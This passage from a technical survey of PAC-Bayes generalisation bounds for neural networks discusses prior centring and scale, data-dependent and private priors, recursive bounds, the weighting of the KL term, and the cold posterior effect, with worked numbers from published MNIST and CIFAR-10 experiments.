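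If the prior is centred at zero, the initial weights w₀ can add a huge amount to the KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy drew these weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.04, truncated at two standard deviations. For their network with one hidden layer of 600 units, which has 471,000 parameters, the squared length of w₀ is then about 580. Their optimisation starts from a prior variance of e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025. At that variance, with a prior centred at zero, w₀ alone would add about 118,000 nats, or more than two nats per training example. A wider prior would reduce this amount, but it would increase the KL divergence for weights with a small posterior variance.

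Dziugaite and Roy attribute the advantage of centring the prior at the random initial weights w₀ to the symmetries of the network. A prior centred at zero gives the same probability to all copies of a solution that differ only in the order of their hidden units. The initial weights are already closer to some copies than to others, and gradient descent probably does not reverse this.

Ideally, all the copies would count as one network. With a symmetric prior, spreading Q evenly over the copies leaves its predictions unchanged, never raises the KL term and may lower it. Dziugaite and Roy prove that the saving is at most the logarithm of the number of copies. One hidden layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, so the saving is at most about 3,240 nats. But they saw no tractable way to compute the KL divergence of such a mixture, and breaking the symmetry with w₀ avoids the problem.

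The random draw of w₀ seems to matter little. When García-Pérez and colleagues repeated their MNIST runs with ten random seeds, two standard deviations of the certificate from the exact inversion was only 0.006, compared with 0.042 for the error of the untrained prior.

### The scale

The prior scale s determines how much the KL term grows when a weight moves away from the prior's centre and when its posterior narrows. If s is very small, the KL term keeps the posterior close to the prior's centre. If s is very large, moving the weight adds almost nothing to the KL term, but Q must be far narrower than P for the network to fit the data, which increases the term.

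The previous section's example of a single weight with a quadratic loss shows both effects. Only s varies in the table. The curvature is fixed at 0.01, the KL weight at 0.0001, and the distance from the prior's centre to the loss minimum at 0.2. The loss and the objective are in units of 0.0001.

| Prior scale s | Share of the way to the minimum | Best σ | KL term (nats) | Loss | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
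| 0.01 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.071 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.100 | 1.83 | 0.50 | 2.33 |

At s = 0.01 the KL term is tiny because the weight has hardly learned anything. At s = 1 the weight fits the data best, but nearly all of its KL term comes from shrinking the noise to a tenth of the prior's width. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues saw a similar pattern in whole networks, where larger scales made training unstable and smaller ones kept the posterior from exploring the weight space.

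The best scale depends on the curvature, which differs between weights, so one scale for the whole network is a compromise. In the convolutional network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained on MNIST, every σ started at 0.05, and during training the σ values shrank most in the input and output layers. They suggest trying a different scale for each layer, and Zhang and colleagues later trained one per layer. The benefit may be small for priors centred on trained weights, since Dziugaite and colleagues estimated that a separate prior variance for every weight would help little compared with a shared one.

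### Paying for a grid of scales

Nobody knows the best scale in advance, and choosing it by looking at the certificate makes the prior depend on the data. The correction for several candidate priors described earlier, called a *union bound*, solves this. If the C candidate scales are fixed beforehand, it adds log C nats to the KL term. For the seven scales in the grid of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, this is 1.95 nats, or 0.00006 per example if the bound uses 30,000 examples.

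Dziugaite and Roy (2017) chose the prior's variance from an infinite grid, which added about 12 nats to the complexity term of their bound. Neighbouring variances on the grid differ by 1%. This fine spacing matters because the network's 471,000 parameters share one variance, so even a small error in it adds up. Rounding to the nearest value on the grid adds at most about 3 nats to the KL divergence. If each variance were double the previous one, rounding could add over 12,000 nats for the same Q.

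A union bound covers only the list of prior scales chosen in advance, so adding another after seeing a disappointing certificate invalidates the guarantee. In practice, computing time is the bigger limitation, because a grid search trains a new network for every scale. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this by training the prior variance along with the weights and then rounding it to a scale on the list.

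### Training the prior on part of the data

Choosing a better centre for the prior requires data. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed in 2007 to split the training set, learn the prior from one part and compute the bound on the other. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues developed the method further in 2012. Both papers dealt with support vector machines.

Call the two parts S₁ and S₂, with n₁ and n₂ examples. Once S₁ is given, a prior trained on it is fixed as far as S₂ is concerned, so the theorem applies to S₂ alone. As Clerico and colleagues write it out, the bound becomes

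L(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( L̂₂(Q), (KL(Q||P₁) + log(2√n₂/δ)) / n₂ ),

where L̂₂ is the empirical risk on S₂ and P₁ is the prior trained on S₁. Q may still depend on all the data. The division by n₂ instead of n is the price. If half the data go into the prior, the KL term has to fall by at least half before the bound gains anything.

For neural networks it usually falls far more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with the quadratic objective, and report a certificate of 0.2165 with a data-free prior and 0.0155 with a prior trained on half the data. The 0.0155 is probably a little too low, for the reason given earlier, but correcting it would hardly change the comparison. The test error of the randomised network also fell, from 0.0513 to 0.0104.

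Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a prior trained on data can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior, so using data can help even when the oracle prior is known. They proved this for a bound that is linear in the KL term, and gave an example with a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. A few input dimensions carry the signal and very many carry only noise. The learning algorithm passes through the data once with step size 1/t, so early examples influence the weights much more than late ones, and their noise stays in the weights. The trained weights therefore vary so much between datasets that the bound is vacuous even with the oracle prior. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound falls to about 0.15. Those examples account for 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise, because the squared step sizes 1/t² shrink quickly. The other 76 examples remain for computing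 the bound.

Ordinary training resembles this example if its early steps largely determine where it ends. To test this, Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on only the first part, giving both the same initial weights and the same order of examples at the start. The two networks' weights agreed more closely when the shared part was larger. They centred the prior on the second network and Q on the first. The best certificate on MNIST was about 0.11, whereas the best earlier one for the task was 0.46, from a prior that favours compressible networks. The certificate got looser when they trained the first network to a lower training error, presumably because the extra steps moved the weights in ways that could not be predicted from the second network.

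Another experiment minimised the bound itself, starting from the trained prior. Test error fell steeply as the share of the data used to train the prior rose, up to about 90%. A 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached a test error of about 0.20 with a certificate of about 0.23, compared with a test error of about 0.16 from ordinary training.

### How much data to give the prior

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, varied the share of the data used to learn the prior on six datasets. For three of them, the table gives the certificate and, after the slash, the randomised network's test error. Spambase contains emails to classify as spam or not, and Har contains sensor recordings of six human activities.

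| Share of data in the prior | Spambase (3,680 training examples) | Har (about 8,200) | MNIST (60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.485 / 0.406 | 0.789 / 0.758 | 0.321 / 0.220 |
| 10% | 0.213 / 0.153 | 0.072 / 0.063 | 0.082 / 0.075 |
| 25% | 0.197 / 0.133 | 0.042 / 0.036 | 0.047 / 0.046 |
| 50% | 0.127 / 0.065 | 0.037 / 0.024 | 0.030 / 0.027 |
| 75% | 0.144 / 0.056 | 0.035 / 0.023 | 0.028 / 0.023 |
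| 90% | 0.182 / 0.062 | 0.037 / 0.018 | 0.026 / 0.022 |

Training the prior on even a tenth of the data greatly improves the certificate. The best share depends on how many examples remain for the bound. On Spambase, a 90% share leaves only n₂ = 368 examples, and the term log(2√n₂/δ)/n₂ alone is 0.020 nats. On MNIST, the same share leaves 6,000 examples, and the certificate is still improving at that point.

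The certificate also depends on how the prior is trained. Ordinary training on S₁ overfits easily because no KL term constrains the weights at this stage, so the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. In the six-dataset study, setting aside 5% of S₁ to pick the best prior improved the certificate on four datasets, even though it left fewer examples for training the prior. *Mixup*, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, made the certificates worse on the tabular datasets but helped when images were scarce. With a quarter of MNIST, a tenth of which was used to train the prior, it lowered the certificate from 0.110 to 0.065.

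### The train-test-split objection

García-Pérez and colleagues leave data-dependent priors out of their 2025 experiments. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using them amounts to a train-test split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. The prior is then the trained network, S₂ is its test set, and the posterior hardly differs from the prior.

The table lists some of the CIFAR-10 results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, along with two MNIST runs. It compares the mean network of the prior with the randomised network that training returns.

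| Network | Share of data in the prior | Objective | Certificate | KL per example | Test error, prior mean | Test error, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0% | quadratic | 0.2165 | 0.1039 | 0.9478 | 0.0513 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 50% | quadratic | 0.0155 | 0.0001 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | classic | 0.1667 | 0.0003 | 0.1490 | 0.1475 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | quadratic | 0.1806 | 0.0028 | 0.1490 | 0.1463 |
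| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | λ | 0.2121 | 0.0133 | 0.1490 | 0.1437 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | λ | 0.3730 | 0.0611 | 0.2518 | 0.2307 |

With the data-free prior, training lowered the error from 0.95 to 0.05. With the trained prior on MNIST, training made no difference. In the 15-layer quadratic run, the test error fell from 0.1490 to 0.1463, which is less than the sampling error of either figure (about 0.0036 with 10,000 test images). The KL term in that run is at most 140 nats, for a network with 13 million weights.

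A plain test set would also have given a tighter guarantee. If the mean network of the 15-layer prior misclassified 14.9% of the 15,000 images not used to train it, the held-out Chernoff bound would limit its risk to 0.157 with δ = 0.025, below every PAC-Bayes certificate for that network in the table. The bound would also apply to a single fixed network and need no sampling of weights.

Without data-dependent priors, however, the bounds are much looser. García-Pérez and colleagues report that with data-free priors, networks of nine or more layers get only vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10. Their best CIFAR-10 certificate with a data-free prior is 0.738, for a four-layer network with about 10,000 parameters.

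Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress that training after the prior does improve the network on CIFAR-10. The best example is in the last row of the table, where the λ objective lowered the test error by 2.1 points. With half the data again used for the prior, the gain shrinks to 1.7 points for 13 layers and 0.7 for 15. The λ run's certificate of 0.3730 is also much looser than the 0.2901 of the classic run, whose posterior was no better than its prior. For the nine-layer network, moving another 20% of the data into the prior lowered the prior's error by 3.5 points, from 0.2518 to 0.2169, so the same images helped more in training the prior than in the step after it.

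The comparison in the table is slightly unfair to the posterior, because it compares a network without noise to one with noise. The study of six datasets also gives the error of the randomised prior. With half the data used for the prior, the posterior slightly lowered this error, from 0.031 to 0.027 on MNIST, from 0.227 to 0.212 on Electricity, a dataset about electricity prices, and by at most 0.002 on the other four.

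A second defence is that every example helps train the network, whereas a conventional split never lets the test examples influence it. S₁ trains the prior, S₁ and S₂ together train the posterior, and S₂ certifies the posterior. But the KL term limits how much S₂ can influence the network, and when that term is close to zero, S₂ does little besides certify. This may also be why, in the six-dataset study, the certificate on MNIST stayed between 0.028 and 0.030 as the network grew from 179,000 to 2.4 million parameters, since a test-set bound does not depend on network size either.

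Dziugaite and colleagues defend these priors on different grounds. They concede that anyone who only wants the tightest bound on the risk should train on most of the data and hold out a small part. But they want to understand why training generalises, and a held-out test only certifies that it did. A bound with a data-dependent prior also measures how well part of the data predicts where training will end. The objection still holds for certification, at least for the settings that give the tightest certificates. It is weaker when the prior is poor. On MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that after only one or two passes of prior training, later training on the bound still improved the network greatly.

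### Priors that use all the data: differential privacy

Splitting the data is wasteful if the prior can learn from all the examples without depending much on any one of them. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, turned this idea into a bound. A randomised procedure is *ε-differentially private* if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is small, the outcome reflects the distribution of the data far more than the particular sample. For a prior chosen by such a procedure from all n examples, the theorem holds with a larger tolerance,

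kl(L̂(Q)||L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + log(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε·√(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms that contain ε add 0.0056 nats per example at ε = 0.1 and 0.506 at ε = 1. The prior can therefore depend on the data only if ε is well below 1, which leaves the prior fairly vague.

To get a private prior, Dziugaite and Roy started from the Gibbs distribution, with τ = 1/w, the inverse of the KL weight. One draw is private with ε = 2τΔ/n, where Δ is the range of the loss. A larger τ gives a better centre for the prior but a larger ε. Exact draws are intractable, so they used *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), gradient descent with added noise. The distribution of its iterates approaches the Gibbs distribution in the long run. Dziugaite and Roy proved that a prior mean close enough to a private one still gives a valid, somewhat looser bound.

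They could not measure how close their runs had come. They checked for certificates below the test error and found none, but they note that the bounds may have been too loose to reveal a problem.

The MNIST experiments drew the prior's centre with τ = 1,000, which added only about one percentage point to the bound. They then continued with a larger τ to get the posterior.

| τ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
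|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

The last column uses a 2013 result by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor. Their prior is the Gibbs distribution with the true risk in place of the training loss. Nobody can compute that prior, but they proved an upper bound on its KL term that depends only on τ, n and δ. This bound must hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels, so it becomes useless once τ is large enough for the network to memorise the training data. The private prior keeps the actual KL term, which stays smaller on data that are easy to learn.

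Still, the private prior did much worse than a prior trained on a separate part of the data. With the same fully connected architecture, and using half the data to train the prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a test error of 0.0202 and a certificate of 0.0279. Their certificate also does not depend on any assumption about the convergence of SGLD.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

A split also discards information. The examples in S₁ say something about how good the prior is, but the bound uses only those in S₂. If one splits the data many times and lets each posterior serve as the next prior, the final bound depends only on the last and often smallest part. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep the earlier information. For any γ between 0 and 1,

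L(Q) = [L(Q) − γ·L(P₁)] + γ·L(P₁).

The last term is the scaled-down risk of the prior P₁. P₁ is the posterior of an earlier step that started from a data-free prior P₀, so a PAC-Bayes bound with P₀ as the prior can limit its risk using all n examples. The bracket is the *excess loss* of Q over the scaled-down loss of P₁. It needs a bound with P₁ as the prior, computed on S₂ only. If the data are split into more than two parts, one applies the same decomposition to P₁ and repeats it back to P₀, dividing δ among the steps.

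The choice of γ balances two sources of looseness. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary split. With γ = 1 the bracket is close to zero whenever Q and P₁ make the same mistakes, so it is easy to estimate, but all the slack in the bound on L(P₁) carries over to the final bound. With γ = ½, only half of the slack carries over at each step, so after several steps a loose first bound from a data-free prior has little effect on the final bound.

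Under the 0-1 loss, the excess loss on one example can take only four values: 0 if both networks are right, 1 − γ if both are wrong, 1 if only Q is wrong and −γ if only P₁ is wrong. Wu and colleagues extended an existing inequality to variables of this kind, because treating the excess loss as an arbitrary number between −γ and 1 would lose much of the advantage. In their experiments, the recursive bounds were clearly tighter than those from data-free priors and from a single split.

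## How much weight the KL term gets

The hand calculation for a single weight kept the KL weight w fixed. In a PAC-Bayes objective, the bound's formula and the current values of L̂ and K determine w, which differs considerably between published objectives.

### The exchange rate

Let f(L̂, K) be any of the training objectives. The direction of a gradient step depends on the ratio of its two derivatives:

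r = (∂f/∂K) / (∂f/∂L̂).

This ratio is the *exchange rate* between training loss and complexity. A small increase in K lowers the objective only if L̂ falls by more than r times that increase. Because K contains KL(Q||P)/n, the KL weight is w = r/n. Differentiating the bounds gives:

- classic: r = 1/(2√(2K))
- quadratic: r = (1 + √(1 + 2L̂/K))/2, which is 1/λ*
- RTS: r = (1 + √(L̂/(2K))) / (1 + √(K/(2L̂)))
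- exact inversion: r = 1/C, with the C from its gradient

The table gives the rates at the three points used earlier to compare the bounds.

| Objective | L̂ = 0.02, K = 0.01 | L̂ = 0.30, K = 0.01 | L̂ = 0.02, K = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0.94 |
| Quadratic | 1.62 | 4.41 | 1.07 |
| RTS | 1.33 | 4.32 | 0.44 |
| Exact inversion | 1.15 | 3.30 | 0.41 |

With 60,000 examples, 60 extra nats raise K by 0.001. At the first point, the training loss has to fall by 0.0035 to offset this under the classic objective, but only by 0.00115 under the exact inversion. The exact inversion has the lowest rate in every column, so at these points all the closed forms keep Q closer to the prior than the theorem requires. In the third column, which is close to where data-free runs on MNIST end, the quadratic objective's rate is 2.6 times the exact rate.

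These numbers contradict García-Pérez and colleagues' claim that their RTS run on MNIST got its good 0-1 certificate because RTS underweights the KL term. By the formulas, the RTS exchange rate is below the exact one only when L̂ is less than roughly a tenth of K. Their RTS run ended with L̂ = 0.050 and K = 0.065, where the RTS rate is 0.90 and the exact rate is 0.74. The run did end with a larger KL term than the run on the exact inversion. The exchange rate doesn't explain that difference, but a different prior scale or the choice of run may be the reason.

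The rate is highest at the start of training, when K is close to zero. The quadratic and RTS rates are then about √(L̂/(2K)), and the exact rate is smaller by a factor of √(1 − L̂). For an untrained ten-class network with a 90% error rate and 50,000 training images, the rate is about 48 for the quadratic and RTS forms and 15 for the exact inversion. This may explain a CIFAR-10 result from García-Pérez and colleagues, who trained a five-layer network with 12,266 parameters on objectives corrected for the 0-1 loss. With the quadratic and RTS forms, the KL term ended at zero and the certificate above 0.9, so the network had learned nothing. With the exact inversion, the certificate was 0.756.

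### The weight that Bayes' rule gives

Bayesian statistics offers a natural reference point for the KL weight. Let CE(Q) be the average cross-entropy on the training data, neither clipped nor rescaled, for networks drawn from Q. The divergence of Q from the Bayesian posterior is

KL(Q||Bayesian posterior) = n·CE(Q) + KL(Q||P) + log p(S).

Here p(S) is the *evidence*, the probability that networks drawn from the prior assign, on average, to the training labels. It does not depend on Q. Since the left side is never negative, −n·CE(Q) − KL(Q||P) is at most log p(S), and for this reason it is called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Maximising the ELBO brings Q as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior, a method known as *variational Bayes*. Dividing by n shows that this is the same as minimising

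CE(Q) + 1 · KL(Q||P)/n.

Variational Bayes gives the KL term a weight of exactly 1 relative to the summed negative log-likelihood. At that weight, the Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Germain, Bach and two co-authors showed this link between PAC-Bayes and Bayesian learning in 2016.

Blundell and colleagues turned the ELBO into a training method for neural networks, Bayes by Backprop, in 2015. They put a factor η in front of KL(Q||P)/n and chose it with a validation set. In the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the Bayes by Backprop objective is L̂ + η·KL/n. Rivasplata and colleagues interpret tuning η as a search through balls of different sizes around the prior. A Q that minimises the weighted sum also has the lowest loss among all distributions whose KL term is no larger than its own, since any of these with a lower loss would also have a lower sum. A smaller η corresponds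 to a larger ball.

### A hidden factor of 11.5

PAC-Bayes training is not close to Bayesian training, even with an exchange rate near 1, because the surrogate loss is cross-entropy divided by 11.5. The following comparison is derived from the formulas, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do not report it.

Apart from the clipping, the sum that training minimises is

CE(Q)/11.5 + r·KL(Q||P)/n = (1/11.5) · [ CE(Q) + 11.5·r·KL(Q||P)/n ].

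The factor in front of the bracket does not affect where the minimum lies. In Bayesian units, the weight on the KL term is

T = 11.5·r.

T is called the *temperature*, and Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. At the first point in the table, T is 13 for the exact inversion, 15 for RTS, 19 for the quadratic objective and 41 for the classic one. At the end points of the three data-free runs with the fully connected MNIST network, it is 12.2 for λ, 12.6 for the quadratic objective and 14.3 for the classic one. In all but one of these cases, minimising the bound penalises the KL term roughly ten to twenty times as heavily as Bayesian inference would with the same prior.

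The factor depends on the smallest probability that clipping allows. It would be 4.6 with a minimum of 0.01 and 36.8 with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁶. Rivasplata and colleagues tried this range in 2019 and found that lowering the minimum had no effect on training. If they had rescaled the loss, lowering it across that range would have multiplied the KL term's weight by eight. Their result therefore fits their description, which mentions clipping the loss but not rescaling it.

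Part of the factor comes from using a rescaled surrogate in a bound meant for the error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues' correction multiplies the weight on the data term by m, about 3.5 on MNIST, and so divides T by m. T is about 2.3 for their corrected run on the exact inversion, so even an objective that directly targets the 0-1 certificate weights the KL term more heavily than Bayes' rule does.

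### Turning the KL weight down

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that the KL term tends to dominate all their objectives, so the posterior often cannot move far from the prior. A common remedy, which they call the *KL attenuating trick*, is to multiply the KL term by a small factor during training. The certificate stays valid as long as one computes it afterwards with the full KL term.

They tried the trick on MNIST with their four-layer convolutional network. The factor on the KL term is 0.001 in the caption of their results but 0.0001 in the text. The test errors are for the randomised network.

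| Prior and objective | Test error, before | Test error, with the trick | Certificate, before | Certificate, with the trick | KL per example, before | KL per example, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free, quadratic | 0.0513 | 0.0305 | 0.2165 | 0.2824 | 0.104 | 0.217 |
| Data-free, λ | 0.0397 | 0.0222 | 0.2202 | 0.3241 | 0.126 | 0.300 |
| Data-free, classic | 0.0869 | 0.0343 | 0.2277 | 0.2846 | 0.062 | 0.217 |
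| Data-free, weighted sum | 0.0154 | 0.0107 | 0.3645 | 0.4974 | 0.395 | 0.640 |
| Data-dependent, quadratic | 0.0104 | 0.0101 | 0.0155 | 0.0296 | 0.0001 | 0.0104 |

With a data-free prior, the trick lowered every test error but raised every certificate. For the quadratic objective, test error fell by 2.1 percentage points and the certificate rose by 6.6 points. With a data-dependent prior, the certificate nearly doubled, while test error fell by only 0.0003, far less than the sampling error on 10,000 images.

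Even before the trick, the weighted sum had the lowest test errors in the data-free runs. Its randomised network made less than a third as many test errors as the one from the quadratic objective, but its certificate was 15 points looser. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried values of η from 0.00001 to 0.1 and selected runs by certificate, which always led them to the largest value, 0.1. If they used the same rescaled loss here, η = 0.1 means T ≈ 1.15, almost exactly variational Bayes.

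If the factor of 0.001 multiplies the KL term inside K, K becomes much smaller and the exchange rate of the quadratic formula rises from about 1.1 to 4.1, so the old temperature is not simply divided by 1,000. The new temperature is about 0.05, or 0.006 if the factor was 0.0001. Either way, the trick moves the KL weight in the quadratic run from far above the Bayesian weight to far below it.

The KL terms in the table cannot all come from fully minimised objectives with the same prior. If they did, a run with a smaller KL weight could not end with a smaller KL term. But the quadratic run with the trick has a KL term of 0.217 nats per example, while the weighted sum with η = 0.1 has 0.395 despite a KL weight at least 20 times as large. Either the selected runs had different prior scales or some of them stopped well short of the minimum. The table reliably shows the direction of the trade-off,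 but not how much a given weight would change the error.

### One weight is enough

If the KL weight is adjustable anyway, the choice between bounds matters less. García-Pérez and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose training on one objective ends at a local minimum, where

c_L·∇L̂ + c_K·∇K = 0.

A second objective has the gradient b_L·∇L̂ + b_K·∇K at the same point. Multiply its KL part by

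η = (c_K/c_L) / (b_K/b_L),

the first exchange rate divided by the second. The two gradients are then parallel, so the second gradient is also zero. At the first point in the table of exchange rates, η = 1.15/1.62 = 0.71 gives the quadratic objective the same direction as the exact inversion.

A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum, and García-Pérez and colleagues assume that a good minimum of one objective remains a minimum of the other. For the exact inversion and a plain weighted sum, this assumption isn't needed at the global minimum, because of how the inversion relates to Catoni's bound. For any Q, the exact inversion equals Catoni's bound at the best constant C for that Q, so it is never above Catoni's bound at any other C. Let Q* minimise the exact inversion, with best constant C*. If another distribution had a smaller sum C*·L̂ + K, it would have a smaller Catoni bound at C*,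 and therefore a smaller exact inversion than Q*, which is impossible. So Q* also minimises a weighted sum with a fixed KL weight, and one can find it by trying different weights, without any PAC-Bayes formula in the training objective.

Their MNIST experiment is consistent with the argument. After they tuned the KL weight separately for the quadratic, RTS and exact objectives, all three gave a 0-1 certificate of 0.315. Without tuning, the corrected objectives gave certificates between 0.325 and 0.345.

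García-Pérez and colleagues replace "attenuating" with "modulating" because they found that the best factor for the certificate can be greater than 1. They don't report its values, but the KL terms suggest that it may have exceeded 1 for two objectives. If the tuned runs also used the 0-1 correction, as the column headings indicate, tuning lowered the KL term from 0.136 to 0.114 nats per example for the exact inversion and from 0.164 to 0.117 for RTS, as a factor above 1 would. For the quadratic objective, whose exchange rate is too high before tuning, the KL term rose from 0.083 to 0.107. The lowest test errors on MNIST, however, came with weights far below the one in the formula.

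### Cold posteriors

The same problem occurs in Bayesian deep learning. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predict better at a temperature T below 1 than at T = 1, the value Bayes' rule requires. This is called the *cold posterior effect*. At T = 1, they could even do worse than ordinarily trained networks.

The literature applies the temperature T in two ways. A *tempered* posterior raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T, which is equivalent to weighting the KL term, while a *cold* posterior in the strict sense also raises the prior to that power. With Gaussian priors, the two differ only in the prior's scale, because raising a Gaussian to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T.

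If the prior and likelihood were right and the posterior exact, T = 1 would be optimal, so most explanations assume an error in one of these. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to the likelihood, because standard image datasets have very reliable labels and the usual likelihood does not reflect this. Tempering is equivalent to observing each label 1/T times. If the prior on the class probabilities of an image is uniform over c classes, the expected probability of the right label after training is (1 + 1/T)/(c + 1/T). For ten classes this is 18% at T = 1, 55% at T = 0.1 and 92% at T = 0.01. At T = 12, roughly the value in the PAC-Bayes runs, it is 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. The formula treats every image separately, whereas a network shares its weights across images and so learns much more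 than this, but it shows how little influence each label has at T = 12.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, see no conflict between tempering and Bayesian principles. They note that statisticians have long tempered posteriors, and argue that someone who believes the model is wrong should not treat its likelihood as exact. That argument justifies a temperature other than 1 but does not determine whether it should be above or below 1. Grünwald's Safe-Bayes method, for example, corrects for wrong models with temperatures above 1.

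### What a PAC-Bayes bound implies about temperature

Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, argue that Bayesian theory addresses a different question. Its convergence theorems describe how the posterior concentrates on the best parameters as data accumulate, but practitioners judge networks by their loss on new data from a limited sample. A PAC-Bayes bound limits that loss directly, and it contains a temperature:

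L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + (T/n) · [ KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + Ψ(T) ].

Ψ(T) is the logarithm of the average of exp((n/T)·(L − L̂)) over the prior and over possible datasets. With cross-entropy and T = 1, minimising the right side of the bound over Q is the same as maximising the ELBO, but the theorem does not imply that T = 1 is the best choice. In experiments on three regression datasets and MNIST, the bound closely followed the test loss as T varied.

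The argument shows that T can be chosen freely, but it gives less support to cold temperatures. Ψ(T) depends on the unknown data distribution, so Pitas and Arbel could only estimate it, and they call their bounds oracle bounds. If the loss is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma makes the bound computable by giving Ψ(T) ≤ n/(8T²). The best T is then 1/(2√(2K)), the exchange rate of the classic bound, ignoring a small difference in the logarithmic term. For cross-entropy with a range of 11.5, the best T becomes 11.5/(2√(2K)), which falls below 1 only if K exceeds 16 nats per example, where the bound is vacuous. The exact inversion does little better. It gives T < 1 only if C exceeds 11.5, and for a bound of 20% that requires a surrogate loss below 0.0000025. Computable certificates for cross-entropy therefore lead to warm posteriors in any realistic case.

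*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) also weakens the idea that a little randomness helps. Pitas and Arbel used the *Laplace approximation*, a Gaussian centred on the trained weights whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. As the temperature T approaches zero, the Gaussian shrinks to the single trained network. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets. The coldest temperature, in effect the network without noise, almost always gave the best test accuracy. The best temperature for cross-entropy was below, equal to or above 1, depending on the dataset. Some noise improved *calibration*, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, but reduced accuracy on all but one dataset.

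They also found that Catoni's bound closely tracked the test error as the temperature changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained the mean on one part of the data, centred both the prior and the posterior on it, and evaluated the bound on a separate validation set. The empirical risk in the bound is therefore the noisy network's error on images not used to train its mean, and that error would follow the test error even without a KL term.

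### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024), a doctoral thesis, gives a simpler condition in a chapter written with Wu, Ortega and Masegosa, which is that the cold posterior effect occurs only if the Bayesian posterior underfits. Lowering the temperature of an exact tempered posterior always lowers its average training loss, at a rate proportional to the variance of the log-likelihood under that posterior. If cooling also lowers the test loss, the cooler posterior has lower loss than the Bayesian posterior on both training and test data, so the Bayesian posterior must be underfitting. A wrong prior or likelihood is not enough to produce the effect, because it can cause overfitting instead, and a warmer posterior would then be better.

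The result is nearly true by definition, since cooling always improves the fit to the training data, but it is still useful for diagnosing underfitting in PAC-Bayes training. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the KL weight of the quadratic objective, the randomised network's training error fell from 5.4% to 3.3% and its test error from 5.1% to 3.1%, so the network trained on the full bound was underfitting.

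Zhang and co-authors also prove that every tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for some other likelihood and prior, so tuning T amounts to choosing a better model. Pitas and Arbel (2023) dispute that temperature merely repairs a wrong likelihood or prior. With the data, prior and temperature fixed, their ten networks had similar test errors without noise but clearly different ones with it, which they attribute to differences in curvature. The two results are compatible because Zhang's theorem is about exact posteriors, while Pitas and Arbel studied Gaussian approximations around individual trained networks. Their setting is the relevant one for PAC-Bayes training, which also uses Gaussians.

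Recent work has not settled the cause of the cold posterior effect. *Priors Matter* (2025) found the effect in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error. On small video games, with 50 random seeds for each of five temperatures, agents with colder posteriors clearly scored higher. This is surprising because such agents rely on their uncertainty to explore, and cooling understates it. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as an open question about both priors and inference methods.

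*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) traces one cause of the overestimate to the use of Gaussians with independent weights, the family PAC-Bayes training uses. If the exact posterior is Gaussian, lowering the temperature leaves the mean of the best independent approximation unchanged and shrinks its variance in proportion. In the paper's examples, a suitable temperature below 1 reproduces the exact Bayesian predictions.

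For example, suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two weights. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data add 99 to the *precision* (the inverse variance) of the sum. The exact posterior variance of the sum is 2/199 ≈ 0.010. The best Gaussian with independent weights gives each weight a variance of 1/100, so the sum has a variance of 0.020. This is about twice the exact value, and T ≈ 0.5 corrects it. With 1,000 weights in the sum, the variance is 990 times too large, and correcting it takes T ≈ 0.001. In such a network, a small KL weight can compensate for correlations that Q cannot represent. The certificate still contains the full KL term, so it gets looser even when this compensation improves the predictions.

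## Why the bound stays loose

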